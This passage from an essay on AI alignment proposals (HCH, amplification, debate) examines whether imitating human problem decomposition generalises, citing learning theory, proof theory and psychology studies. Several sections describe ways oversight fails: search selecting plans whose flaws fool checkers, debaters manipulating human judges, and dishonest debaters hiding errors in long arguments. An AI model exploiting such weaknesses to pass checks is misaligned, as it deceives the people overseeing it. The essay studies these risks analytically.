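Harth says that this is only an approximation and that real progress comes in jumps. The exponential growth matters little to the result, because if each answer added a fixed amount instead, the lone thinker would still draw level after 50,000 questions and then pull ahead. The result does require that the lone thinker never stops making gains, which is a generous assumption, since many people have worked on a problem for decades and died without solving it.

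The assumption that every copy starts from the same place matters much more. Suppose a person in the tree spends an hour on the problem, writes up what they have learned, and asks a copy to carry on from the notes. If the notes preserved everything, two people in succession would reach 117², or about 13,800, times the original level. If nine-tenths of the progress were lost at each handover, the second person would start at about 12 times the original level and multiply that by 117, so the chain would still grow about twelvefold with each new person. Losing even a large fraction in the notes therefore doesn't stop the tree. Only an absolute limit on how much understanding a person can take from notes in an hour could stop it. The growth formula doesn't settle whether there is such a limit, which is the same issue as the one about scientists with a week and scientists with ten minutes.

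### What the notes leave out

Harth does have an argument about the notes, called the translation problem. People in a tree can learn from one another only through text. When a branch works for a thousand hours, the person who asked the question receives a written answer but none of the experience gained in that time.

That means nobody in the tree lives long enough to acquire skills that come from seeing many examples. Useful discoveries can also get lost. In the harbour case, a copy asked to find the microbe's price might notice in the quotation that the microbe breeds, but report only "4 million a year". The report is correct, but the person who asked never gets the clue that leads to the recall question.

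The person could ask the tree a meta-question, such as "What should I ask about this microbe?", but Harth doubts that the tree could answer it well. If good sub-questions come out of progress on a problem, the copies would have to make most of that progress before they could name the best ones, so finding them would be about as hard as solving the problem outright. Meta-questions also get harder to ask as the work goes on. At the start, "How should I approach this?" is enough, but an hour later the person also has to write out everything they have figured out so far. Harth's objection concerns how much work the process takes, whereas the regress in the argument about choosing how to choose would keep the process from starting.

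The evidence is mostly introspective. Harth's series began with posts on poor sub-questions, and Harth discovered they were poor only by writing the posts. People also get stuck, which Harth describes as lacking a way to approach the problem more than lacking the answer to some part of it. If a person could always find a useful next sub-question in a bounded time, nobody would get stuck. Harth suspects that finding the decomposition may be most of the work of thinking, and was confident enough to forecast that Ought's experiments with people would fall short.

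The familiar experience of getting stuck suggests that there is no fixed limit to how hard it can be to find the next question. The claim about meta-questions is weaker. A copy who receives one can spend the hour working on the problem itself, find that two promising questions don't help, and recommend a third. The person above then starts with a better question than they would have thought of, even though the copy solved nothing. So the tree can still alternate between asking and solving by spreading the rounds over many people. How well this works again depends on how much of what they learn fits into a report.

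In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano was more hopeful about this. He suggested that people could share a theory that none of them knows in full. One person would be responsible for one constraint that the theory has to satisfy, a second for another, and a third could work with "the theory that satisfies both". Yudkowsky had given calculus as an example of something that short-lived agents couldn't handle, and Christiano replied that people can divide up anything they can formalise. In his view, intuition is mainly a faster way to reach conclusions that people could reach slowly by following the formal rules.

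That seems right for textbook calculus, but it is less convincing for calculus before anyone had the notation, when the person with the idea couldn't yet have written it down for a colleague. In a richer version of HCH, people can return to the same copy and refer others to it. Harth thinks this would help with missing context but do little for the other problems.

### Searching for the question

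Harth concludes that HCH would not be superintelligent unless the tree simply tries every possible decomposition. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, saw no reason to rule that out. Shah had earlier reported a weak intuition that many important tasks are hard to decompose, but thought Harth was picturing too small a tree.

Iterated amplification aims to approximate a massive tree of human reasoners. If each person consults two copies, a tree with a hundred levels contains about 2¹⁰⁰ people, or roughly 10³⁰. Training wouldn't have to run them all. Each round adds a level, so 99 rounds would be enough if every imitation were perfect. Shah allowed for perhaps a hundred times as many rounds because the imitations would be imperfect. Shah didn't expect the reasoning of 10³⁰ people, or even a billion, to resemble anything one person does, and brute force becomes much more feasible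 at that scale.

The number of attempts, 10³⁰, is less overwhelming than it sounds. Suppose a solution depends on a series of good choices, each from ten plausible sub-questions, and nobody can tell which choices were good until the end. Then 10³⁰ attempts are enough to try every possible series of 30 choices. With a thousand plausible sub-questions at each point, they are enough for a series of only ten.

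Nobody will ever run the whole tree. Instead, the trained model has to give the tree's answer in one go. If the tree would have to try 10³⁰ things to reach that answer, the model can match it only by finding a shortcut, and the natural shortcut is a good sense of which sub-questions are worth trying. The ideal tree may not need a decomposition oracle, as Shah's argument shows, but a model that approximates the tree may have to become something like one.

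Christiano suggested a more selective search in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. People sometimes solve problems with a flash of insight, and he proposed simulating this by drawing a large number of proposals from an imitation of a human and checking each one. The imitation needs to produce the brilliant idea only once in a very large number of tries, but the checking has to identify it. Christiano acknowledged that this replaces the task of finding a solution with the task of evaluating one securely.

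"Securely" is there because a large enough search may turn up a proposal that fools whoever is checking. Christiano answered that the checking can be much bigger than the search, with a tree of people examining each proposal. He also argued that the checkers would need only searches easier than the one they were checking, so the difficulty would shrink at each level and the method would not be circular. All of this requires that people can break down the task of evaluation, and he regarded whether they can as the interesting open question.

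A commenter in the same thread objected that some solution spaces are hard to cover systematically, and Christiano replied that the system could pick at random. Searching would be slow, but he didn't think the tree's speed mattered much because it is only a target for training. The commenter also pointed out that the branches of a search often inform one another. A chess player who discovers a trap in one line will look for it in the others, but people in separate branches of the tree don't talk to each other. Christiano replied that a person in one branch could have the other branch's work redone, which would be wasteful but possible.

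The last objection is more serious. If the people in the tree are just carrying out a search procedure, it makes no difference whether they are kind or wise, as long as they do their jobs. The outcome depends on whether the procedure was a good one to run and whether it scores results correctly. In the commenter's view, the proposal moves the alignment problem to the strategy for combining the pieces, where it looks just as hard.

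### Why search brings optimisation back

Imitation was supposed to be safe because an imitator only does the sort of thing that people do. Yudkowsky, despite his doubts, thinks this is a real advantage. In his example, a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether a program solves the cube, but hard to test that it does nothing else, such as send out phone signals by manipulating the computer's memory. A system that optimises for passing the test may produce either kind of program. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer produces what that programmer would have written, without the unwanted extra.

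Search weakens this protection even when every proposal comes from a perfect imitation. Suppose the imitation would produce a certain harmful plan with probability p. If the system draws N proposals and keeps the one that scores best, it keeps the harmful plan with probability at most N × p. If p is one in a billion, this bound is one in a hundred million for ten proposals, but for a billion proposals it is 1, which rules nothing out. Cohen and Hutter argue that a system which behaves like no human is a bad imitation. Their argument applies to each proposal, but not to the best-scoring one chosen from a billion.

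Hard problems make this worse because good solutions to them are rare. Suppose one proposal in ten billion solves the problem, and one in a hundred million is a flawed plan that the checkers pass by mistake. A single proposal would almost never be such a flawed plan, but a search that runs until something passes will stop at one about 99 times in 100. In the harbour, the flawed plan might use a version of the microbe that supposedly dies without a chemical the city supplies. The microbe would look easy to recall, but it would soon evolve to live without the chemical. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the checkers, because the search selects for whatever they approve, including plans whose flaws they miss.

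Something similar could happen without any deliberate search. Each person in a tree decides which messages to pass upwards. In a large enough tree, some branches will return arguments that are urgent, persuasive and wrong, and people will tend to pass these further up than dull, correct ones.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that even well-meaning agents can collectively carry out harmful optimisation, and that this would put the project back where it started. He claims that good enough checking can prevent it. He may be right, and a modest search does seem compatible with most of what makes imitation attractive. But the safety of a large search depends on the quality of the checking, and using familiar human steps makes the search safer only if people can do the checking in such steps too.

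### Debate

Debate avoids the problem of finding sub-questions by leaving that task to AI systems. In Harth's idealised version, one AI system answers a question and explains its answer. A second system disputes one statement in the explanation. The first system then explains that statement, the second disputes part of the new explanation, and so on, until the first system ends the debate. A human judge then tries to verify the last disputed statement. The first system wins if the judge succeeds, and the second wins if the judge is unsure or finds the statement false.

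The judge sees one branch of the argument and doesn't have to think of any of it. Harth illustrates this with the problem about the operator T. The proof uses a theorem that T must stretch, shrink, flip or flatten some vector without otherwise changing its direction. If T multiplies that vector by λ, then T² + T + I multiplies it by λ² + λ + 1, and this number is always positive. Applying the operator again and again therefore never turns the vector into zero. Suppose that the second system disputes the step showing that the number is positive, which rests on the equation

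λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.

A judge who remembers school algebra can verify this without knowing what an operator is. Other steps would be harder to check, but following a step is still usually easier than inventing it. The debaters act as the decomposition oracle, and Harth describes ideal debate as HCH with that oracle added.

Debate also does better in the harbour case, at least in theory. Suppose the first system recommends releasing the microbe because it is cheap, works and is legal. Under Harth's rules, its explanation must state that these three facts together imply that the city should release the microbe. The second system can dispute that inference by pointing out that the city could never take the microbe back. In a system that had only copied the purchasing officers' three questions, nobody would have a reason to look for a fourth.

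Debaters are rewarded for winning a human's verdict, so their decompositions don't have to resemble anything in a human demonstration. The objection that nobody has demonstrated the choice of sub-questions therefore doesn't rule out debate. But debate's safety then rests on the hope that a liar will lose to an opponent who can expose the lie, rather than on imitation. Yudkowsky's worry about systems that learn to manipulate the people who score them applies directly to debaters.

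Harth put the chance that debate has no fundamental flaw at about 80 per cent, and the chance that the ideal version would work at around 60 per cent. Results in practice have been less encouraging. When a dishonest debater spreads an error across a long argument, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the statement that contains the error, which leaves it with a search problem of its own.

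## What mathematics says about step size, chain length and invented lemmas

Even an honest argument can go wrong if it is long. If each step of a hundred-step argument is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole argument is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the whole argument to be right 99% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.99% of the time. Splitting every step in two doubles the number of steps, so it makes the whole argument more reliable only if the chance of error in each step falls by more than about half.

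The number of possible arguments also grows very quickly with length. A hundred familiar moves make 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different chains of ten steps. Recording them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Nearly every ten-step chain is therefore new to an imitator, even one that has seen every move thousands of times, which seems to prove the objection.

But the count matters only if the right next step depends on the whole chain so far. If someone picks two fifty-digit numbers at random, almost certainly nobody has ever added that pair before, but each column involves only two digits and a carry. That makes 200 possible cases, and schoolchildren have seen them all. In the harbour example, whether to ask about recall next depends on a line in the quotation about breeding and on what the council has already asked. Ordinary demonstrations can cover the choice if it depends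 on a few features like these, but not if it depends on every earlier step taken together.

### How many chains a learner has to see

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, worked out how many chains a learner has to see before it can handle the rest. With D possible moves at each of T positions, about D ln(100DT) randomly chosen chains are enough. For a hundred moves and ten positions, that is about 1,150 of the 10²⁰ possible chains. The learner only has to see each of the 1,000 pairs of move and position. A random chain misses any given pair 99% of the time, so after 1,150 chains there is about a 1% chance that some pair is still missing.

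However, the learner also needs worked examples of the new chain to tell which moves the chain contains. For the kind of puzzle that Abedsoltan and colleagues tested, their formula gives roughly 110 examples for a ten-step chain drawn from a hundred possible moves. An unprecedented problem comes with no worked examples, so the theorem explains how a system can carry out a new combination after someone has demonstrated it, but not how the system would choose the combination.

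In the puzzle, a model is given a row of bits and must determine whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. It has to infer the positions from examples. With fifteen bits and seven secret positions, training on 122 versions of the puzzle was enough for over 95% accuracy on the roughly 6,400 versions it had not been trained on.

The model's success depended heavily on which puzzles the researchers left out of training. With ten bits and three secret positions, they removed every puzzle whose secret positions included both 4 and 6, and the model still scored 96.2% on those puzzles. When they instead removed every puzzle with 5 as its second secret position, the model scored 45.6% on those, about the same as guessing. It could handle a new combination of familiar positions, but failed when a familiar position appeared in a new place in the order. These were small models on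 an artificial task, but a system that has encountered the recall question only in planning hearings might fail in the same way when it handles a purchase.

### The best size for a step

Whether smaller steps help depends on how the error in a step changes with its size. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, measure a step's size by the number of options, m, that the model chooses between. They treat each question as a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is roughly the number of independent features that matter. Each option is the right answer in its own region of that space. The model learns from D examples, split equally among the options.

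Adding options hurts in two ways. There are fewer examples of each, so the typical distance from a new question to the nearest example with the same answer grows in proportion to (m/D)^(1/d). The regions also lie closer together, so the model's confidence has to change more steeply between them, and the steepness grows at least in proportion to m^(1/d). The error is at most the steepness times the distance. If the steepness is no greater than it has to be, that gives

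error ∝ m^(1/d) × (m/D)^(1/d) = m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d).

Now suppose the problem has N possible answers. A chain of n steps with m options each can reach all of them if mⁿ = N, so n = ln N / ln m. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is no more than the sum of the chances for the separate steps. Leaving out the factor for D, which stays the same throughout, the total is

(ln N / ln m) × m^(2/d).

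This is smallest when ln m = d/2. The best number of options per step is therefore m* = e^(d/2), and the best number of steps is (2/d) ln N.

With d = 4 and 4,096 possible answers, the formula gives these relative errors:

| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

For a problem with 4,096 possible answers, the error is lowest with about 4.2 steps of about 7.4 options each. Splitting the problem once, into two equal steps, removes three-quarters of the error, while going from four steps to twelve raises it by half. The error also depends on where the splits fall. Two steps of 64 options give an error of 16, but a choice between 2 options followed by a choice among 2,048 gives about 47, even though both chains reach the same answers.

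The best step size also depends on the model. Nadgir and colleagues expect more capable models to capture more of the features that matter, which raises d and favours fewer, larger steps. With d = 8, the best chain for the same problem has about two steps, and twelve yes-or-no questions do worse than answering in one go. A very good imitator may therefore be most accurate with steps too large for a person to check easily, which is awkward for people who want small steps for that purpose.

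The formula compares upper limits on error, so it predicts the general pattern more than exact values. In an experiment with an image classifier, error rose roughly as m^0.31 when the categories grouped similar things. When the researchers grouped things at random, the number of categories made little difference, as expected if the options must correspond to connected regions. Small models trained on artificial reasoning tasks also made the fewest errors when every step had the same number of options, and in some experiments with large language models, chains of intermediate length worked best.

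None of this shows how to find the options. Nadgir and colleagues say their theory covers errors in choosing a path through a tree of reasoning, not errors in learning the tree. They assume the model can already tell which next steps are plausible. If the harbour system's tree has no branch for recall, choosing well among the other branches will not help.

### Learning from complete traces

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to test whether longer reasoning takes more demonstrations to learn. In the model, a fixed rule reads everything written so far and adds one symbol. After T applications of the rule, the last symbol is the answer. The learner has a class of candidate rules and sees problems that one of them has solved, with either the complete trace or only the answer.

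Suppose there are a million candidate rules. A rule that gets more than 1% of traces wrong has at most a 0.99ⁿ chance of matching n random demonstrations. For n = 1,850, that chance is below one in a hundred million, so the chance that at least one such rule among the million matches every demonstration is below 1%. The learner can therefore safely pick any rule that matches them all.

This argument doesn't depend on T because the same rule produces every step. If each step had its own rule, there would be a million to the power T combinations of rules to eliminate, and the number of demonstrations needed would grow in proportion to T.

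Realistic classes contain infinitely many rules, so instead of counting rules, theorists use the VC dimension, the largest number of yes-or-no questions that the rules in a class can answer in every possible combination. Joshi and colleagues showed that for a class with a finite VC dimension, the number of complete traces needed grows no faster than the logarithm of T. If the examples contain only answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to T.

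*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) then removed the logarithm, showing that the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with length when the learner sees complete traces. If the learner sees only answers, the number can grow at essentially any rate, from not at all to in proportion to length, depending on the class of rules. Hanneke and colleagues compare complete traces to watching a mathematician's false starts, which Xiang and colleagues had found missing from written mathematics.

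Their bound could still be much larger than necessary for some classes. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, found the best possible one. For rules that write only two symbols, the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where V is the VC dimension, ε is the share of traces the learner may get wrong, and δ is the chance of an unlucky set of demonstrations. Learning a single step costs the same, even though one wrong symbol makes a whole trace count as wrong.

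Li's method is far too slow to use because it has to consider every trace the candidate rules could produce, again for each new problem. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same bound more simply when there are two symbols. They train several models on random resamples of the demonstrations and let them vote on each symbol. Different models tend to go wrong at different steps, so the majority is usually right at every step. With a single model, even one that fits all the demonstrations, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the logarithm of T.

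These results make the 37% figure from the start less worrying. It assumes that each step stays 99% reliable however long the chain is. But a demonstration with a hundred steps contains a hundred examples of the rule at work, so a longer demonstration gives the learner more to learn from as well as more to get right.

### What an unprecedented problem breaks

The theorems assume that one fixed rule from the class produced all the demonstrations, but real demonstrations come from many people who would break down the same problem differently. The theorems also assume a single correct output. Hanneke and colleagues point out that this excludes tasks such as theorem proving, where several proofs may be valid. Most decisions also have more than one good decomposition.

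The important assumption for an unprecedented problem is that new problems come from the same source as the training problems. The promised error rate is an average over that source. If one training problem in 200 involves something irreversible, a system could get every one of those wrong and still have an error rate below 1%.

If no training problem involves anything that breeds, the rules "start with the price" and "start with the price, unless the thing breeds" both match every demonstration, and the theorems allow the learner to pick either.

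*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a formula for what happens when the sources differ:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here B is the largest possible penalty for an answer, n is the number of demonstrations, and Δ measures how much the sources of the training and test problems differ. Δ is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they have no problems in common. At Δ = 1, the right-hand side is more than B, so the formula doesn't rule out even the largest possible error, though the system might still do well. More demonstrations from the training source shrink the last term but don't change Δ.

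*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) drops the assumption and lets an adversary choose each problem. The learner sees the correct trace after each answer. For suitable classes of rules, the total number of mistakes has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the traces.

With a million candidate rules, for instance, the learner can follow the majority of those that have been right so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so there can be at most 19 mistakes, however strange the problems are. But somebody has to supply the correct trace after each mistake. The adversary also decides where the mistakes fall, so one of them could be a council's decision to release the microbe, which can't be undone even if the council learns from it.

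### When only the steps are familiar

The imitation proposal requires only the steps to resemble steps in earlier problems, not the whole problem to be familiar. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove that when a model has learned single steps and must complete a chain it has never seen, its error on the chain is at most a constant times the sum of its errors on the steps. The constant depends on how many symbols the model writes in each step, not on the number of steps. Each unfamiliar step adds a further term to the bound.

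This supports the idea of handling new problems through old steps, as long as "step" is used in the theorem's sense. There, a step is the whole page the model receives as input, together with the next line it should write. A familiar operation on an unfamiliar page can therefore count as an unfamiliar step.

Their experiment suggests that this matters in practice. The task applies a list of operations, such as reversing or rotating, to a row of symbols. A language model trained on single operations got 92% of three-step chains right and 22% of nine-step chains. If each step had stayed as reliable as in the short chains, and errors were independent, the model should have got about 77% of the nine-step chains right. So the steps became less reliable in longer chains, perhaps because a prompt listing nine operations was unlike anything in training.

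A model trained on three-step chains with the steps written out scored 79% on nine-step chains, compared with 5% for a model trained on the same chains without the steps written out. When the model's intermediate lines no longer restated the current input and the remaining operations, accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%. Harth had a similar worry about the notes in an HCH tree.

In all of these tests, the prompt listed the operations in order, so the model never had to plan them itself.

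### Linking facts that never appeared together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) let models choose their own intermediate steps. Their everyday example is the climate of France's capital. Articles about France usually name the capital but don't describe its climate, while articles about Paris do. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" first lets a model connect two facts that rarely appeared together in its training data.

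In symbols, suppose a model has seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C. It can estimate how likely C is, given A, by adding up over the possible values of B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A).

A learner that has seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C, can estimate how A relates to C by going through B, if B carries all of A's influence on C. Prystawski and colleagues proved that when variables form a chain and training shows only neighbouring pairs, an idealised learner estimates how distant variables are related more accurately by going through the variables in between than by guessing directly.

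They then built ten networks, each with a hundred yes-or-no variables that influenced one another, and trained a small language model from scratch on samples from each. Each sample showed only one neighbourhood of the network, and certain pairs of variables never appeared together. The model was tested on estimating one variable in such a pair from the other.

The models could answer directly, work through intermediate variables the researchers supplied, or choose their own. Their choices worked about as well as the ideal ones, and both beat direct answers. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. In 70% of cases, the variables a model chose carried all the influence between the pair.

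This counts against the strong form of the objection. The models usually found a good route between the two variables in a held-out pair, though no demonstration had shown them how. They could do this because each variable tended to lead them to its neighbours, much as Simon's architect moves from utilities to heating. When the researchers took the neighbourhoods from a different network, so that the variables in a sample mostly had little to do with each other, the models found a good route only 34% of the time.

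The harbour system would likewise depend on texts that discuss breeding and recall together to get from one to the other. Purchasing records are more like the mismatched neighbourhoods, since they list price next to permits no matter what the council is buying.

The experiment needed no new concepts, because every useful variable already had a name in the training data. Prystawski and colleagues note that people also reason with abstract principles, and that allowing abstract steps makes it much harder to choose useful ones.

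### Proofs without lemmas

Logicians have studied a precise version of the trade-off between small steps and invented ones. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen wrote down rules of proof that mostly take statements apart. To prove "A and B", for example, one proves A and then proves B. The exception is the cut rule, which allows the use of a lemma:

If A follows from the premises, and C follows from the premises together with A, then C follows from the premises.

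Someone working backwards from C has to think of A, which could be any statement. Gentzen proved that the cut rule is never necessary, because a mechanical procedure called cut elimination turns any proof with lemmas into one without them. Every statement in the new proof is a part of the premises or the goal, although the reasoner may still have to choose which objects to substitute for "every x". This seems to answer the objection, since all the sub-questions come from the problem itself.

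But proofs without lemmas can be extremely long. In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov separately described families of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas. Without lemmas, the shortest proofs grow like a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), that gains a level with each theorem in the family. A tower of five twos equals a number with 19,729 digits.

In *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984), George Boolos gave an example that is easier to picture. Suppose that the number 1 has some property, and that whenever x has it, so does x + 1. Doubling 1 a total of 128 times gives 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which must also have the property. A proof without lemmas has to reach that number by adding 1 at a time. A computer that had written a billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10²⁷ steps.

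With a lemma, the proof takes only a few thousand symbols. A number x is "good" if it has the property and adding x to any number with the property gives another number with the property. The premises make 1 good. If x is good, so is x + x, because adding x + x is the same as adding x twice. Applying this 128 times, starting from 1, shows that 2¹²⁸ is good.

The idea of a good number isn't in the problem, which is only about adding 1. Someone who works only with parts of the problem would never find it. But replacing a particular number with a general one is a standard move in mathematics, and Polya recommends trying a more general problem. So a sub-question that isn't in the problem can still come from a familiar habit.

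This is only an analogy for imitated reasoning. A formal proof stays correct however long it is, but an imitator would make mistakes long before it had taken 10³⁸ steps. Many theorems have lemma-free proofs of a reasonable length, and nobody has shown that practical decisions are more like Boolos's example than like these theorems.

Programs can find some lemmas without copying them from a person. Stefan Hetzl and colleagues have developed methods that look for repeated patterns in a lemma-free proof and introduce lemmas to shorten it. These methods need the lemma-free proof as input, so they can't be used when that proof is too long to write down.

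HipSpec, a prover that Koen Claessen and colleagues presented in 2013, generates small equations about the functions in a problem, tests them on random values, and tries to prove those that pass so that it can use them as lemmas. The number of possible equations grows very quickly with their length, so this method works best when the missing lemma is short. AI provers now propose lemmas too. HipSpec can search freely because it must prove a lemma before relying on it, whereas a council has no such check for a plan to recall the microbe.

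## Experiments on how people and teams split problems

If a council's plan leaves out an important question, the council has to notice the gap itself. Psychologists have tested how well people notice such gaps using a familiar problem, a car that won't start.

### What people miss when a branch is missing

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known of these experiments in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Ninety-three people saw the whole tree. Two other groups, of 29 and 26 people, saw trees with three branches missing and weren't told that anything had been removed. These groups could still answer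 correctly by counting the missing causes under "all other problems".

The average answers, out of 100 failures, were:

| Branch | Whole tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not shown |
| Ignition | 14.4 | not shown | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | not shown |
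| Vandalism | 5.1 | not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

Based on the first group's answers, the share of failures assigned to "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8% in the first shortened tree and 61.1% in the second, but it rose to only 14.0% and 22.7%. People gave most of the removed causes' share to the causes still listed, so the battery's share rose from about a quarter of all failures to more than two-fifths.

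Telling people to consider whether the tree was complete only partly helped. Experienced mechanics raised their estimates for "all other problems" about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and lay people, found that people who knew more were more accurate but also didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three of the possible reasons for this. The missing causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so count a starter fault under "battery". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The mechanics' better performance fits the idea that people fail partly because they don't think of the missing causes. But a council could also fail for the last reason.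 If a consultant gives it a list with the headings price, performance and permits, the council may take the list as evidence that nothing else matters much.

People also judge probabilities badly when the list of possibilities is complete. Fox and Clemen (2005) showed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that probability estimates depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities. They suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance and then adjust too little for what they know. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which sets out to replicate a related experiment from 2003, illustrates this with a question about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week. People may start near one-half if they think of two possibilities, that it will be or it won't, but near one-seventh if they compare Sunday with each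 of the other days.

The effect on a decision could be large, even if the adviser's knowledge of the microbe stays the same. Suppose an adviser believes there is a 10% chance that the microbe will do serious damage, but starts from an equal split among the outcomes on the form and moves only halfway to that belief. If the form lists "damage" and "no damage", the adviser starts at 50% and reports 30%. If it lists damage and four harmless outcomes, the adviser starts at 20% and reports 15%. If it lists four kinds of damage and one harmless outcome, the adviser starts at 80% and reports 45%.

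Fox and Clemen found this bias in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes dividing up possibilities for clients, showed it too. So a poor decomposition can do harm even when it includes the right question, because it can change people's answer.

### When splitting an estimate helps

Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (1994) studied when estimating the parts of a quantity and multiplying them is more accurate than estimating the quantity directly. They reanalysed two published studies and found that splitting had improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was very large and people were very unsure of it, but not on six others. They then ran new experiments with 10 problems, 280 people and 1,078 estimates. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made other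 estimates worse.

Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the council wants to know how many pieces of plastic enter the harbour each year. A direct guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The council might instead multiply the number of residents, the pieces each one throws away, and the share that reaches the water. If each part is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 3^√3, or about 7, which is much better than the direct guess. But if a harbour official can guess how many tonnes the skimming boats collected last year to within a factor of 2, splitting that question into three parts with errors of the same size makes the estimate worse.

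The improvement also depends on the errors cancelling. An optimistic person who estimates all three parts might overestimate each by a factor of 3, which would make the product too high by a factor of 27.

The researchers wrote the sub-questions in these experiments, so the results show how much a sensible split helps once somebody has found one. They also show that people who know how to split a quantity still have to judge whether splitting it would help. An imitator that learned mostly from demonstrations by people estimating huge, obscure quantities might learn to split every question, including those that a glance at the accounts would settle.

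### Carrying a split over to a new problem

A student can follow a worked example and still be lost when the next problem looks slightly different. Richard Catrambone (1998) tested whether better examples could prevent this. His students learned to use the Poisson distribution, a formula that uses the average number of events to give the chance of each possible number.

Most of the work lies in finding the average. Suppose that of 200 lawyers, 20 own no briefcase, 170 own one and 10 own two. The example would calculate

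(0 × 20 + 1 × 170 + 2 × 10) / 200 = 0.95.

A student who learns this as "multiply the pairs, add them up and divide" gets stuck on a problem that states the total number of briefcases, or gives it as the sum of several counts, because there are no pairs to multiply. To address this, Catrambone labeled the steps that produce the total. The label marks those steps as a group with its own purpose, known as a subgoal.

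Students who had studied labelled examples did better on problems where they had to find the total in a new way. Even a label with almost no meaning could help, apparently because it led students to work out for themselves why the steps belonged together. This is encouraging for imitation, because a learner may get more from demonstrations that mark where each part of the reasoning begins, even when the calculations are the same.

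However, the new problems kept the old subgoals. Students still had to find a total and divide it by the number of people, and only the steps for getting the total changed. The harbour council has the opposite difficulty, because it knows how to answer every sub-question but has to think of the right one. Catrambone's results show that people can adapt a decomposition to a new problem that needs different steps, but not that they can find a different decomposition when the old one no longer fits.

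Carlos Correa and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that. They proposed that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the plan much worse. For example, if a traveller has three options at every junction and the destination is eight junctions away, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, routes to consider. If the traveller first picks a good halfway point, there are 81 routes to it and 81 from it, or 162 in all. A bad halfway point also shortens the search, but it leads to a detour.

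Correa and colleagues computed their theory's predictions for all 11,117 ways of connecting eight places in a network so that each can be reached from the others. They then ran an experiment with 806 people on 30 of these networks, chosen at random. Participants practised getting from place to place and answered questions about which places they would use as subgoals.

Their choices fitted the theory better than two rival accounts of how people ought to divide up tasks. A simple rule of thumb, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places, fitted best. Correa and colleagues showed that this rule usually picks subgoals that save planning effort, so people may get most of the benefit without calculating that effort.

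This is good evidence that people can find a decomposition for themselves in a setting they haven't seen before, since nobody had shown the participants where to split these networks. But people find their way around new places all their lives, so each network was a new instance of a familiar kind of problem. Participants also had time to practise and only eight places to choose from. A council can't pick the question "could we recall it?" from a map of the harbour decision, because nobody has drawn that map, and even if someone had, the question might be missing from it.

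### Programming in ten-minute turns

Participants in these studies worked alone and could see the whole problem. Factored cognition, as proposed, is more demanding because each person sees only part of the problem and has only a few minutes. Ought tried this approach with volunteer programmers between September and November 2018.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some insight and then a program. One simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received the problem and had ten minutes to write notes and code. A second player, who had seen none of this, continued from those notes and code for the next ten minutes. The relay went on until someone computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

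The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four. The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would take between 20 and 90 minutes to solve each problem.

The low success rate partly reflects how little time and how few players each problem got. The players put in 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. A single programmer might well have failed to finish many of the harder problems in that time. Only 25 of the 40 problems had more than five players. The organisers concluded that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient than people working alone, but they had not carefully compared the two. They also thought players might improve with practice.

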